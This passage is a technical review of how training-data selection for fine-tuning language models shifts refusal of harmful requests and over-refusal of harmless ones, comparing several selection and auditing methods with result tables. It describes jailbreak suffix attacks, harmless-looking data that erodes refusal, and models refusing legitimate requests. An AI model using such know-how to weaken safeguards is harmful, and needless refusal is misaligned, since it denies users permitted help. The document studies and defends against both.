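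In another respect, selection can be worse than response tuning, because it can keep bad pairs. Suppose a pool contains the former partner's prompt with directions as the response. Response tuning would delete the prompt and leave harmless directions for finding a phone. A response-only filter might keep the whole example, and fine-tuning on it would teach the model to give those directions to a stalker. A model's pretraining knowledge can make up for a missing example, but here the training data would contradict that knowledge.

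## What selection did to refusal in trained models

Zeng and colleagues trained the same model on differently selected data and measured how often each version refused harmful and harmless requests.

### Four selectors compared

The pool held about 300,000 prompt-response pairs covering conversation, reasoning, code, factual questions, advice and safety refusals. The model was a Llama 3.1 8B already trained to follow instructions. Zeng and colleagues scored examples during training, so the scores could change as the model did. They gave every selector the same budget of training tokens and ran each one with three random seeds.

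The experiments compared random selection with three alternatives. Loss selection keeps examples whose responses have low probability under the current model. Quality selection keeps examples that a judge, a reward model or a simple rule rates highly. Diversity selection uses embeddings to cover as much of the pool as possible. The table gives the results when each selector kept 10% of the pool.

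| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% |

Diversity selection changed refusal by only about one point on each measure. Quality selection made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Loss selection was worse than random on both measures, because the model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. The quality and loss selectors were within 0.8 points of each other on the task score but 8.2 points apart on refusal of harmful requests, so a developer who compared only task scores would have missed the difference in refusal.

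Zeng and colleagues don't state which text they embedded for the diversity result. The result would be good evidence about prompt-agnostic selection if they embedded only the responses, but it has little bearing if they included the prompts. They also describe the selector as using "embedding coverage, clustering, or farthest-first traversal" without specifying which.

Loss selection uses the prompt but still gave the worst refusal results. It is also puzzling that the model refused fewer harmful requests, since refusals were 1.25 times as common in the loss-selected data as in the pool.

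One possible explanation is that the extra refusals followed harmless prompts. For a model that has already had safety training, loss is low when a refusal follows the former-partner prompt or directions follow the lost-phone prompt. Loss is high when the two responses are swapped, so a selector that favours high loss would tend to keep the swapped examples. Training on them would produce the pattern in the table. The published figures can't confirm this because they don't separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones.

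### How the audit works

Zeng and colleagues call their procedure Alignment Drift Auditing. It measures selection drift, the difference in behaviour between a model trained on a selected subset and one trained on a random subset of equal size.

1. Select a subset with each method, using the same token budget.
2. Fine-tune the same starting model on each subset, with identical training settings.
3. Measure task performance and eight behaviours: helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal, length, truthfulness, agreement with a user's false claims, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and expressed uncertainty.
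4. Label the selected examples by features such as length and refusal, and compare how common each feature is in the subset and in the pool.
5. Report the direction of each change as well as its overall size.

Equal token budgets matter because a selector that tends to pick long responses would otherwise yield more training text from the same number of examples. The procedure also controls for topic. If loss selection picks many coding examples, the auditor compares the selected subset with a random one that has the same share of coding.

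The overall size of the drift is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{w_j\,\Delta_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in behaviour $j$ compared with random selection, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that behaviour across random seeds, and $w_j$ is an optional weight. With weights of 1, a behaviour that moved by one standard deviation contributes 1 to the sum.

| Selector | 1% of pool | 5% | 10% | 25% |
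|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Quality | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The drift shrinks as the budget grows, as expected, since a larger subset has to resemble the pool more closely. Quality selection's lead over random selection on the task score also shrinks, from 4.6 points at a 1% budget to 2.1 points at 25%. Zeng and colleagues give refusal rates only for the 10% budget, so the sweep doesn't show whether refusal followed the same trend.

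The reported numbers don't fit the formula. With weights of 1, $D$ can't be smaller than any single behaviour's contribution. Quality selection raised over-refusal by 4.8 points and had a drift $D$ of 0.36, so the standard deviation of over-refusal across seeds would have to be at least 4.8/0.36, or about 13 points. But over-refusal with random selection averaged only 9.6%, and three runs could have that average and that spread only if their rates were about as uneven as 0%, 4% and 25%.

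If results varied that much between seeds, a 4.8-point rise would be well within that variation. If they varied by a more ordinary 1 point, the drift would be at least 4.8, more than ten times the published figure. Weights far below 1 could explain the mismatch, but the paper doesn't report any. The ranking of the selectors may still be right, but a drift of 0.36 can't be read as about a third of a standard deviation.

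### How much could be chance

The refusal rates are easier to interpret than the drift sizes, but they have no published margins of error. Zeng and colleagues resample the three seeds many times and count a behaviour as changed if the resulting 95% interval excludes zero. With only three seeds, that interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. It excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which would happen a quarter of the time even if selection had no effect.

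Other work suggests that results can vary a good deal between seeds. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Averaging three runs removes some of this noise, but quality and loss selection moved refusal of harmful requests only 3.9 and 4.3 points from the random baseline, in opposite directions, so either shift could still be noise. The 8.2-point gap between the two methods is harder to attribute to chance.

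### Refusing more everywhere or in the right places

A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become more cautious in general or that it has become better at recognising which requests to refuse. To separate the two, Zeng and colleagues define a refusal margin for each prompt $x$:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

They estimate it from the probabilities of a few typical opening phrases. If selection changes the model's weights by $\Delta\theta$, the margin changes by approximately

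$$\Delta m(x) \approx \langle u, \Delta\theta \rangle + \langle V(x), \Delta\theta \rangle$$

Here $u$ describes how a change in the weights affects the average margin over all prompts, and $V(x)$ describes how the effect on the margin for prompt $x$ differs from that average effect. The first term is therefore a global shift, equal for every prompt, and the second is a shift that depends on the prompt. If the margin rises by 1 after both phone prompts, the shift is entirely global. If it rises by 1 after the former-partner prompt and falls by 1 after the lost-phone prompt, the shift depends entirely on the prompt, and the model has become better at distinguishing the two.

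The published refusal rates are enough for a rough version of this calculation, which uses the change in the log odds of refusal as a proxy for the change in the margin. If harmful and harmless requests are weighted equally, the global shift is the average of their two changes, and the prompt-dependent shift is half the difference between them.

| Selector | Change, harmful requests | Change, harmless requests | Global shift | Prompt-dependent shift |
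|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Quality | +0.28 | +0.46 | +0.37 | −0.09 |
| Loss | −0.26 | +0.18 | −0.04 | −0.22 |

A positive number in the last column would mean that the model separated harmful from harmless requests better than after random selection. None of the three selectors achieved this. Quality selection mostly made the model more cautious everywhere, which is also what a filter that ignores prompts and favours refusals would do. Loss selection hardly changed the overall tendency to refuse but weakened the distinction between the two kinds of request. (Alignment-Aware Selection, a fifth method from the same paper, limits such changes by matching the selected data to the pool.)

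When refusal changes by different amounts on harmful and harmless prompts, the result is not always an improvement. Loss selection produced such a difference and made the safety boundary worse, although Zeng and colleagues describe this kind of difference as a sign of a "more conditional safety boundary".

### Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal when none of the examples looks harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, training on Alpaca's general instructions weakened refusal in all 21 runs across seven chat models and raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points. Datasets built around a single kind of task mostly changed harmful compliance by only a few points.

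He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that some fine-tuning examples weaken a model's refusals far more than others. After removing explicitly harmful examples and safety refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on either 100 examples that their method had flagged or 100 random ones. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no fully harmful answers to the 520 harmful test requests.

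| Training data | Harmful compliance, Alpaca | Harmful compliance, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 flagged examples, best method | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Comparing the model's internal representations worked best on Alpaca, while comparing gradients (the changes that training on an example would make to the model's weights) worked best on Dolly. The Dolly result had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. Even so, both flagged sets weakened refusal much more than random sets did, and the examples flagged with Llama 2 7B also weakened it in three other models. Many of these examples were ordinary lists or mathematics questions.

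The same scores can identify safer training data. He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 school mathematics problems. Harmful compliance was 41.0% when the problems were chosen at random and 19.4% when they were the lowest-risk ones. Mathematics accuracy was similar, at 21.0% and 19.2%.

Training on a harmless list can weaken refusal because it makes the model more likely to answer in general. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but the activations had moved in the direction associated with complying. The model could still recognise a harmful request but had become more likely to answer it.

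This resembles a global shift in refusal. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and fine-tuning divides the odds of refusal by 10 for every prompt. The model then refuses about 66% of harmful requests and about 0.5% of harmless ones. A developer who measured only refusals of harmless requests would conclude that the model had improved.

### What newer detection methods add

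A content filter that checks an example for harmful text finds little in a list of holiday ideas. Newer methods instead estimate how training on the example would change the model. All three methods below use the prompt.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LARF, which first finds the layer of the model that most affects refusal. It slightly strengthens or weakens each layer and counts how many borderline requests the model then refuses. At the most sensitive layer, LARF compares each training example with two averages, one for harmful requests followed by harmful answers and one for the same requests followed by refusals. Examples closer to the harmful-answer average get a higher risk score.

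Li and colleagues removed the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 examples from datasets on programming, medicine and mathematics. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, harmful compliance averaged 2.7 points lower than after random removal. The improvement was clearest on the programming data, at 4 to 6 points, and was less than 1 point on the mathematics data. Task performance hardly changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

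DataShield measures how far a training example would push the model towards compliance. The developer takes 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and uses the average difference between the model's activations on the two as a compliance direction. The method then scores each training example by how much further its response lies in that direction than the model's own response would. Generating a response to every prompt is slow, so the method uses the model's activation at the end of the prompt instead.

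Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples before fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful compliance on one benchmark was 32.5% with Alpaca, compared with 61.75% without filtering. With Dolly it was 47.0%, compared with 80.5%. These are large improvements, but the model had complied with only 11.0% of the requests before any fine-tuning. The comparison also lacks random removal, so some of the benefit could come from training on less data. (Some rows of results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on Dolly are identical where they should differ, probably through a copying error, so the Llama 3.1 figures are safer to use.)

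Their comparison with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, shows that an example whose text is rated safe isn't necessarily safe to train on. They ranked Dolly with each method and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 examples that the method rated safest. The model complied with 2.0% of harmful requests when trained on DataShield's selection, 66.75% when trained on Llama Guard's, and 37.0% when trained on random examples. Llama Guard did find many of the risky examples at the other end of its ranking, perhaps because Dolly isn't entirely harmless. One Dolly question, for example, asks how to fake an illness to skip school.

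In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradient tracing to make the same kind of estimate for a much larger dataset, the 939,343 examples in Tülu 3. They calculated the weight update each example would cause in a small model and compared it with the updates from 43,469 unsafe responses. To save time, they used only the last four blocks of the network, and the calculation took about an hour on eight processors. They removed the 20% of examples whose updates were most similar to those from the unsafe responses and trained four models on the rest, with three seeds each.

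The table shows how often a jailbreak succeeded. The attack adds a string of text, optimised against the model, to a harmful request.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge reading the text | 20% removed by gradient tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
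| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Gradient tracing did best for every model. The judge was given both the prompt and the response, but it barely improved on random removal for two of the four models, so having the prompt was not enough to find these examples.

Part of the gain may be a general increase in caution. Models trained after gradient tracing had over-refusal rates close to those of models trained on all the data. But for three of the four models, over-refusal was higher after gradient tracing than after random removal. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rates were 67.1% and 61.6%.

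With Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as gradient tracing removed up to 20% of the data, but returned to 39.0% when it removed 40%. This may be because the method also discards safety training. Even at the 20% setting, it removed 39% and 41% of the examples in Tülu 3's two main safety subsets. It discarded a bare refusal of a request about illegal pornography but kept a refusal that offered a legal alternative to dogfighting. The score compares each example only with unsafe responses, and a refusal may look similar to them partly because it follows the same kind of request. Discarding refusals would be a serious mistake in a dataset with few of them.

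In preference data, the harmful signal can be visible in the text. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, reports that preference training made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction or hypothetical scenarios. The interpretability company Goodfire found the same loss of robustness after DPO on two public preference datasets, Dolci and Tülu 3. It traced part of OLMo's problem to pairs in Dolci whose preferred response went along with a harmful request while the rejected one discouraged it. A reviewer could recognise such a pair by reading the prompt and both responses, but a filter like *REAL*'s could not because it ignores the labels.

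### When removing examples doesn't remove the behaviour

Removing the training examples most associated with a behaviour may not change that behaviour. In a forum post, Rosser and Lee describe testing this on a reduced version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning that used about 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an argument, and refusing potentially harmful requests.

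Every training example was scored for each behaviour using several methods, including a language model judge, a classifier trained on the model's activations, and gradients. The 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores were removed, and the retrained model was compared with one trained after random removal. For most behaviours, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained variations of "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it less. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce bold formatting in the model's answers either.

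The scoring methods themselves could work. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated test questions. Removing a random half of the data reduced the rate to 13.9%. The judge correctly identified 97% of the financial examples, and removing the half it scored highest reduced the rate to zero.

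The difference is probably because OLMo 3 had already learned many of the other behaviours before fine-tuning. Its earlier training included a lot of assistant-style text, so almost any fine-tuning data could bring them out. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, it still presented both sides of arguments and used some bold formatting.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced it more than random removal did, and training on coding problems alone didn't increase it at all. Adding the highest-scoring examples back to the coding data brought refusal back. In this model, refusal depended on a limited set of fine-tuning examples, so a selection method that discarded those examples could remove a behaviour that the rest of the data would not restore.

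The experiment measured refusal on potentially harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether removing those training examples would also reduce over-refusal, or whether a developer could use the same scores to change one rate without changing the other.

The judge succeeded in this study, where it had to find examples that teach a model to refuse, and did poorly in gradient tracing's comparison, where it had to find examples that weaken refusal. Examples that teach refusal are mostly refusals, which a judge can recognise by reading them, but those that weaken it can be ordinary answers to ordinary questions. A developer can therefore find and protect the refusals in a dataset with fairly little effort, but to find the harmless-looking answers that weaken refusal, they have to estimate each example's effect on the model or train a model and test it.

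## Keeping context in the selected data and checking the result

A developer curating a safety dataset can avoid many of these losses by deciding what to protect before scoring anything. The procedure below combines methods from several papers, none of which tests the whole sequence.

1. Label each example by the type of request and by what the response does.
2. Find the contrast pairs and tie their members together, so that both stay or both go.
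3. Remove near-duplicates only among examples with the same label.
4. Set a quota for each label and select within it.
5. Compare the result with a random subset of equal size.

### Labelling requests and responses

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, sort safety examples into four types, using a classifier called WildGuard.

| Type | Request | Response | Subject of an example |
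|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Harmful | Refuses | Stealing from Starbucks |
| T2 | Harmful | Helps, but safely | Religious customs that others find intolerable |
| T3 | Harmless | Refuses | The laws on store robberies in Kentucky |
| T4 | Harmless | Helps | Cooking |

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on several mixtures, each containing 20,000 general instructions and 50 examples of a single type. T1 examples reduced harmful output the most.

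A curator also needs a fifth type, for harmful requests with unsafe answers. The dataset that Pham and colleagues sorted contains responses written to be safe, but an ordinary pool may include unsafe ones. A person should classify requests whose purpose is unclear.

Pham and colleagues paid about $0.70 to have GPT-4o mini rewrite roughly 3,000 harmful answers as refusals, and labelling that many by machine should cost no more. Label error is a bigger concern than cost. For instance, the response in the Kentucky example begins "No, robbery is illegal", which is arguably a poor answer rather than a refusal.

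Classifier errors matter most when a label is rare. Suppose 50 examples in a pool of 10,000 are unsafe answers, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 45 unsafe answers and 199 acceptable ones. Deleting everything flagged would lose the 199 acceptable answers, probably including many to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Reading all 244 flagged answers at a minute each would take about four hours, but it would not find the 5 unsafe answers that the classifier missed.

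Zeng and colleagues correct for such errors when they estimate how common a label is. If $o$ is the share the classifier flags, $f$ its false-positive rate and $m$ the share of true cases it misses, the corrected share is

$$\frac{o - f}{1 - f - m}$$

In the example this is $(0.0244 - 0.02)/(1 - 0.02 - 0.1) = 0.005$, which is the true share of 50 in 10,000. The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which examples are mislabeled. To measure $f$ and $m$, a person has to label a few hundred examples of each kind.

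### Pairing and deduplicating

Some contrast pairs are already known because annotators wrote the two prompts together. To find others, a developer can embed the prompts and list pairs that are close together but have different labels, such as the lost-phone prompt, answered with directions, and the former-partner prompt, answered with a refusal. Both prompts in a pair get the same identifier, and every later step treats the pair as one item.

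Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones seem worth this protection. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes extracting the cues in harmful training requests that a model learns to associate with refusal, and using them as harmless training examples. With Llama 2, mixing in general Alpaca instructions left strong over-refusal, while mixing in the extracted cues kept it much lower and still improved safety.

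Finding pairs takes time because someone has to read the candidates. Skipping this check is risky because a wrong label can create a false pair. If a needless refusal is labeled as a correct one, pairing prevents every later filter from removing it.

Deduplicating within each label keeps the filter from comparing the two halves of a pair. To keep stock refusals of different requests, the filter should drop an example only if both its prompt and its response are close to those of one already kept. If some refusals still have to go, FairDeDup's rule could determine which to keep. This deduplication needs little computing, but it leaves more near-copies in the data. A copy with the wrong label survives and wastes a place. Label errors can also put both halves of an unrecognised pair under one label, where the filter could remove one.

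### Quotas for each kind of example

Pham and colleagues use behaviour-aware sampling, which keeps only T1 examples and spreads them across categories of harm. One version, SSS-B, draws the same number at random from each category. Another, Cossim-B, takes the examples most similar to another dataset's labelled examples of each category. The table gives the average harmfulness of the trained model's responses, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Without safety data, the average was 2.37.

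| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Random | SSS-B | Cossim-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The main result is a 41% reduction in harmfulness, from 2.37 to 1.39. The abstracts of this paper and its conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, give the amount of extra data as 0.05%, but adding 100 examples to 20,000 is an increase of 0.5%.

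Selection accounts for only part of the reduction, since 100 random safety examples lowered harmfulness by 22%. The Cossim-B figures come from single runs, and the score got worse when the method added 50 more examples, so the score of 1.39 may be partly luck. The 33% reduction from SSS-B is more dependable because it is averaged over several runs. With 1,000 examples, the choice of method makes little difference.

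Over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of safety examples. A quota of only refusals gives a model no new examples of when to help, so a curator also needs a quota of harmless requests that look harmful.

Combining five behaviour labels with 14 categories of harm makes 70 groups, each with a quota of about 14 examples in a subset of 1,000. If a quota exceeds the number of good examples in its group, the developer would have to include poor ones. Choosing at random within each group is a sensible default, as it was with DRoP's quotas for image classes. A developer who prefers to rank examples with a reward model should first run the prompt-swap test on it.

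### Alignment-Aware Selection

Fixed quotas can exclude a very good example because its group is full. Alignment-Aware Selection (AAS), from Zeng and colleagues, instead charges a penalty for departing from the pool's mix of behaviours. It looks for the subset $S$ of at most $B$ examples that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i + \lambda\,c(S) - \rho\,\lVert \mu(S) - \mu(P) \rVert^2$$

Here $s_i$ is an ordinary score such as quality, $c(S)$ rewards coverage, and $\mu(S)$ and $\mu(P)$ list the share of examples with each label in the subset and the pool. The weights $\lambda$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the coverage reward and the penalty. As $\rho$ grows, the subset's mix of labels approaches the pool's.

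The program adds one example at a time. Suppose refusals make up 10% of the pool and 15% of the subset so far. The subset's share minus the pool's share is then 0.05 for refusals and −0.05 for answers. The program multiplies this difference by $2\rho$ and subtracts the result from the candidate's score, so with $\rho = 1$ a refusal loses 0.1 and an answer gains 0.1. A refusal must therefore score 0.2 higher than the best answer to be chosen next. Once the examples are labeled, this adjustment adds very little computation.

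With 10% of the pool, AAS kept nearly all of the improvement in task score from quality selection.

| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average response, tokens | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 0 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 0.36 |
| AAS | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 0.13 |

The drift values have the same problem of scale as those for the other selectors, so their order is more informative than their size. The refusal rates show more directly that AAS stayed close to random selection. Compared with quality selection, it avoided most of the over-refusal but also lost most of the extra refusals of harmful requests. In log odds, refusal rose by about 0.05 for harmful requests and 0.10 for harmless ones. These changes are tiny and don't support the paper's description of AAS as strengthening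 the safety boundary.

An ablation, which tests the parts of a method separately, started from quality selection and added one kind of constraint at a time. Drift was 0.36 with no constraints. Each constraint alone lowered it, to 0.29 for balancing topics, 0.21 for balancing style and 0.18 for balancing refusals. Using all three lowered it to 0.13. Task scores stayed between 71.3 and 71.6. The ablation results don't include refusal rates, so we can't tell from them which constraint reduced over-refusal.

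AAS can miss context because it matches the share of each label separately, and its labels cover the response and the subject but not whether the request is harmful. Adding a label for harmful requests would not be enough, because AAS would still match each share separately. In this invented example, both sets of 1,000 have 100 harmful requests and 120 refusals, so the penalty is zero.

| Request and response | Pool sample | Selected subset |
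|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful, answered | 10 | 60 |
| Harmless, refused | 30 | 80 |
| Harmless, answered | 870 | 820 |

The responses in the subset answer 60% of harmful requests, compared with 10% in the pool sample. Giving each combination of request type and response type its own label fixes this, because the selection can then match the share of "harmful, answered" examples directly.

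### When the pool is the problem

Matching the pool also preserves its faults. If a tenth of the harmful requests in the pool have unsafe answers, so do a tenth of those in a perfectly matched subset. Drift from random selection is then a poor measure of success, because removing the unsafe answers would count as drift.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven tasks, including mathematics and translation, and mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe response.

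| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 20.24 |
| Random | 59.23 | 7.50 |
| Those with the longest responses | 50.19 | 53.74 |
| SSS-B | 27.89 | 6.04 |
| DataRx | 13.70 | 4.31 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made the model far less safe than adding no safety data. The dataset contains both safe and unsafe answers, and so does a random sample of it. Random examples from Aegis, another safety dataset, helped.

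Selecting the longest responses (the row for longest responses) directly tests a response-only score on safety data. With Aegis, choosing by length raised the share of unsafe responses from 7.50% to 53.74%, and the other two models showed similar increases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long responses carry weaker refusal signals. Another likely reason is that a length filter tends to drop refusals.

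A curator should therefore remove unsafe answers and needless refusals before setting quotas, then match the subset to chosen target shares instead of the original pool. Choosing those shares takes judgement, and a mistake will carry over into every later subset, so the dataset's documentation should state the shares used.

### Selecting by what the model already does

SSS-B uses the labels but not the model. DataRx compares the refusal in the dataset with the response the model would currently give. It first averages the model's activations separately for 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 unsafe answers. A response's refusal score is its similarity to the refusal average minus its similarity to the unsafe average, over all layers. The selection score is the refusal score of the dataset's refusal minus that of the model's own response.

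For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.140 and the model's own response scored −0.100, a gap of 0.240. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model already refused, and the gap was −0.024. DataRx would keep the Mount Rushmore example. It would also tend to keep the former-partner refusal if the model currently gives directions.

In the BeaverTails column, limiting the choice to refusals and spreading them over categories reduced unsafe responses from 59.23% to 27.89%, and using the model-based score reduced them to 13.70%. Another table in the paper gives 17.19% for DataRx, which is still below 27.89%. Scoring requires one generated response per candidate, and the scores apply only to the model that produced them. Over-refusal generally rose as safety improved.

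In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) use a related signal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A small classifier uses the model's activations to estimate, at each token, how likely the model is to refuse. In some models this estimate stays high during the reasoning and then drops just before the answer. Yin and colleagues score each example by the size of this drop and select the examples with the highest scores. If the estimate fell from 0.9 to 0.2, for instance, the score would be 0.7.

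The researchers trained two models on 700 of 40,000 safety examples chosen this way. Attack success rates fell from 19–38% to 3–6%. The paper calls this comparable to training on all 40,000, but the full set lowered the rates to 1–2.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from very little data, but the experiment doesn't show how much the selection contributed because it has no comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples. It also doesn't measure over-refusal.

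This score depends on the model recognising the harm. If a model never recognised the former-partner request as harmful, its refusal estimate would be low throughout, so there would be no drop to detect. DataRx could still find the example, because it compares the model's directions with a refusal.

Neither method looks for needless refusals. A developer could try reversing the DataRx score for harmless requests, prioritizing those the model refuses but the dataset contains answers to.

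*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selects from the task data instead. It learns a weight for each example, aiming for a model trained on the weighted data to have a low loss on a separate trusted set. One copy of the model trains on both sets and another on the weighted data alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example conflicts with the trusted set and its weight falls. Most of the experiments used a version that saves compute by omitting the second copy and lowers the weight of examples that the first copy fits badly.

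The training data mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. With Merlinite 7B, training on SEAL's top 80% raised the win rate on safety tests by 15.7 to 19.1 points over training on everything, while a random 80% raised it by 5.0. SEAL had no safety advantage when only 20% of the data was kept, gaining 14.2 to 14.5 points compared with 15.2 for random selection. Learning the weights SEAL uses to rank examples took 14 to 20 hours, about as long as the 16 hours needed to fine-tune on all the data.

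The trusted set in that experiment was ordinary instruction data, which does little to steer SEAL toward keeping contrast pairs. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a similar selector that uses trusted examples checked by clinicians and also includes them in the final training data. A general safety dataset could use hand-checked contrast pairs in the same way.

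### How many safety examples to include

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones was enough to make LLaMA 7B much less harmful. With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts. The researchers suspected this happened because the training data had too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

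Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. A set of safety examples can therefore cover every category of harm but still leave out a common way of phrasing requests.

Newer results support adding harmless look-alikes. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,400 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They chose harmful prompts that covered as many safety-related features of a model's activations as possible for their length. The table gives average rates for Qwen 3.5 9B after training on this set or on existing ones.

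| Training set | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set, 2,400 | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.1% | 28.5% |

The balanced set produced the least over-refusal by a wide margin, though not the safest model. TRIDENT-Edge has no harmless look-alikes, so that comparison reflects the mix of examples more than how Li and colleagues selected them. WildJailbreak has both harmful examples and harmless look-alikes, and the balanced set still did better on both safety and over-refusal with less than 1% as many examples.

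Explanations alone led to less over-refusal than refusal statements at every size that Kim and Kim tested, from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

### Auditing a subset of 1,000 examples

Suppose a developer has a pool of 10,000 examples and wants to release 1,000. The table below uses invented numbers to compare the pool with three subsets: a random one (on average), the top 1,000 from a quality filter, and one chosen by the procedure above. A person has settled the unclear requests.

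| Request and response | Pool | Random | Quality filter | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 800 | 80 | 24 | 80 |
| Harmful, safe partial help | 150 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Harmful, unsafe answer | 50 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | 200 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless, answered | 8,800 | 880 | 952 | 905 |
| Complete contrast pairs | 200 | 2 | 1 | 40 |

In the filtered subset, 9 of the 43 harmful requests (21%) get unsafe answers, compared with 5% in the pool. The subset has only 24 correct refusals, while random subsets would usually have between 64 and 96, so chance can't explain the loss. It could still look good on a general benchmark, and it has fewer needless refusals than a random subset.

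The developer should stop the release because of the nine unsafe answers. Chance alone could produce that many, but each one still demonstrates something the model should not do. Deleting them would not be enough, because the subset would still have few refusals and only one complete contrast pair. The developer should select a new subset from the pool.

The procedure's subset has 40 pairs because the developer reserved places for them. Its zero counts depend on the labels, so someone should read all 95 harmful requests, both halves of every pair and a random sample of the other 865 answers. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the error rate could still be about 1.5%, or some 13 of the 865. Reading the whole subset at a minute per example would take about 17 hours, which is reasonable for data that many people may use.

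Counting can't reveal ordinary answers that weaken refusal, so the developer also has to train models and compare them, as in Alignment Drift Auditing. The developer should compare the selected subset with a random subset of the original pool, to test the whole procedure, and with a random subset of the cleaned pool, to test the selection alone. If the developer adds harmless examples to the selected data, the random data needs them too. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes this control, mixing the same kind of harmless data with both difficult and random safety examples. Training on each of the three subsets with three seeds takes nine runs, which will probably be the most expensive part of the audit.

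The test should use contrast pairs that the developer set aside before selection, and count how many each model handles correctly on both sides. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and models trained on random data from the cleaned pool get 68, 70 and 73 right. If models trained on the selected data get 59, 61 and 64, the developer should not release the subset, even if overall refusal rates are unchanged and every count in the table looks right. The developer would then search the 905 ordinary answers for examples that weaken refusal.
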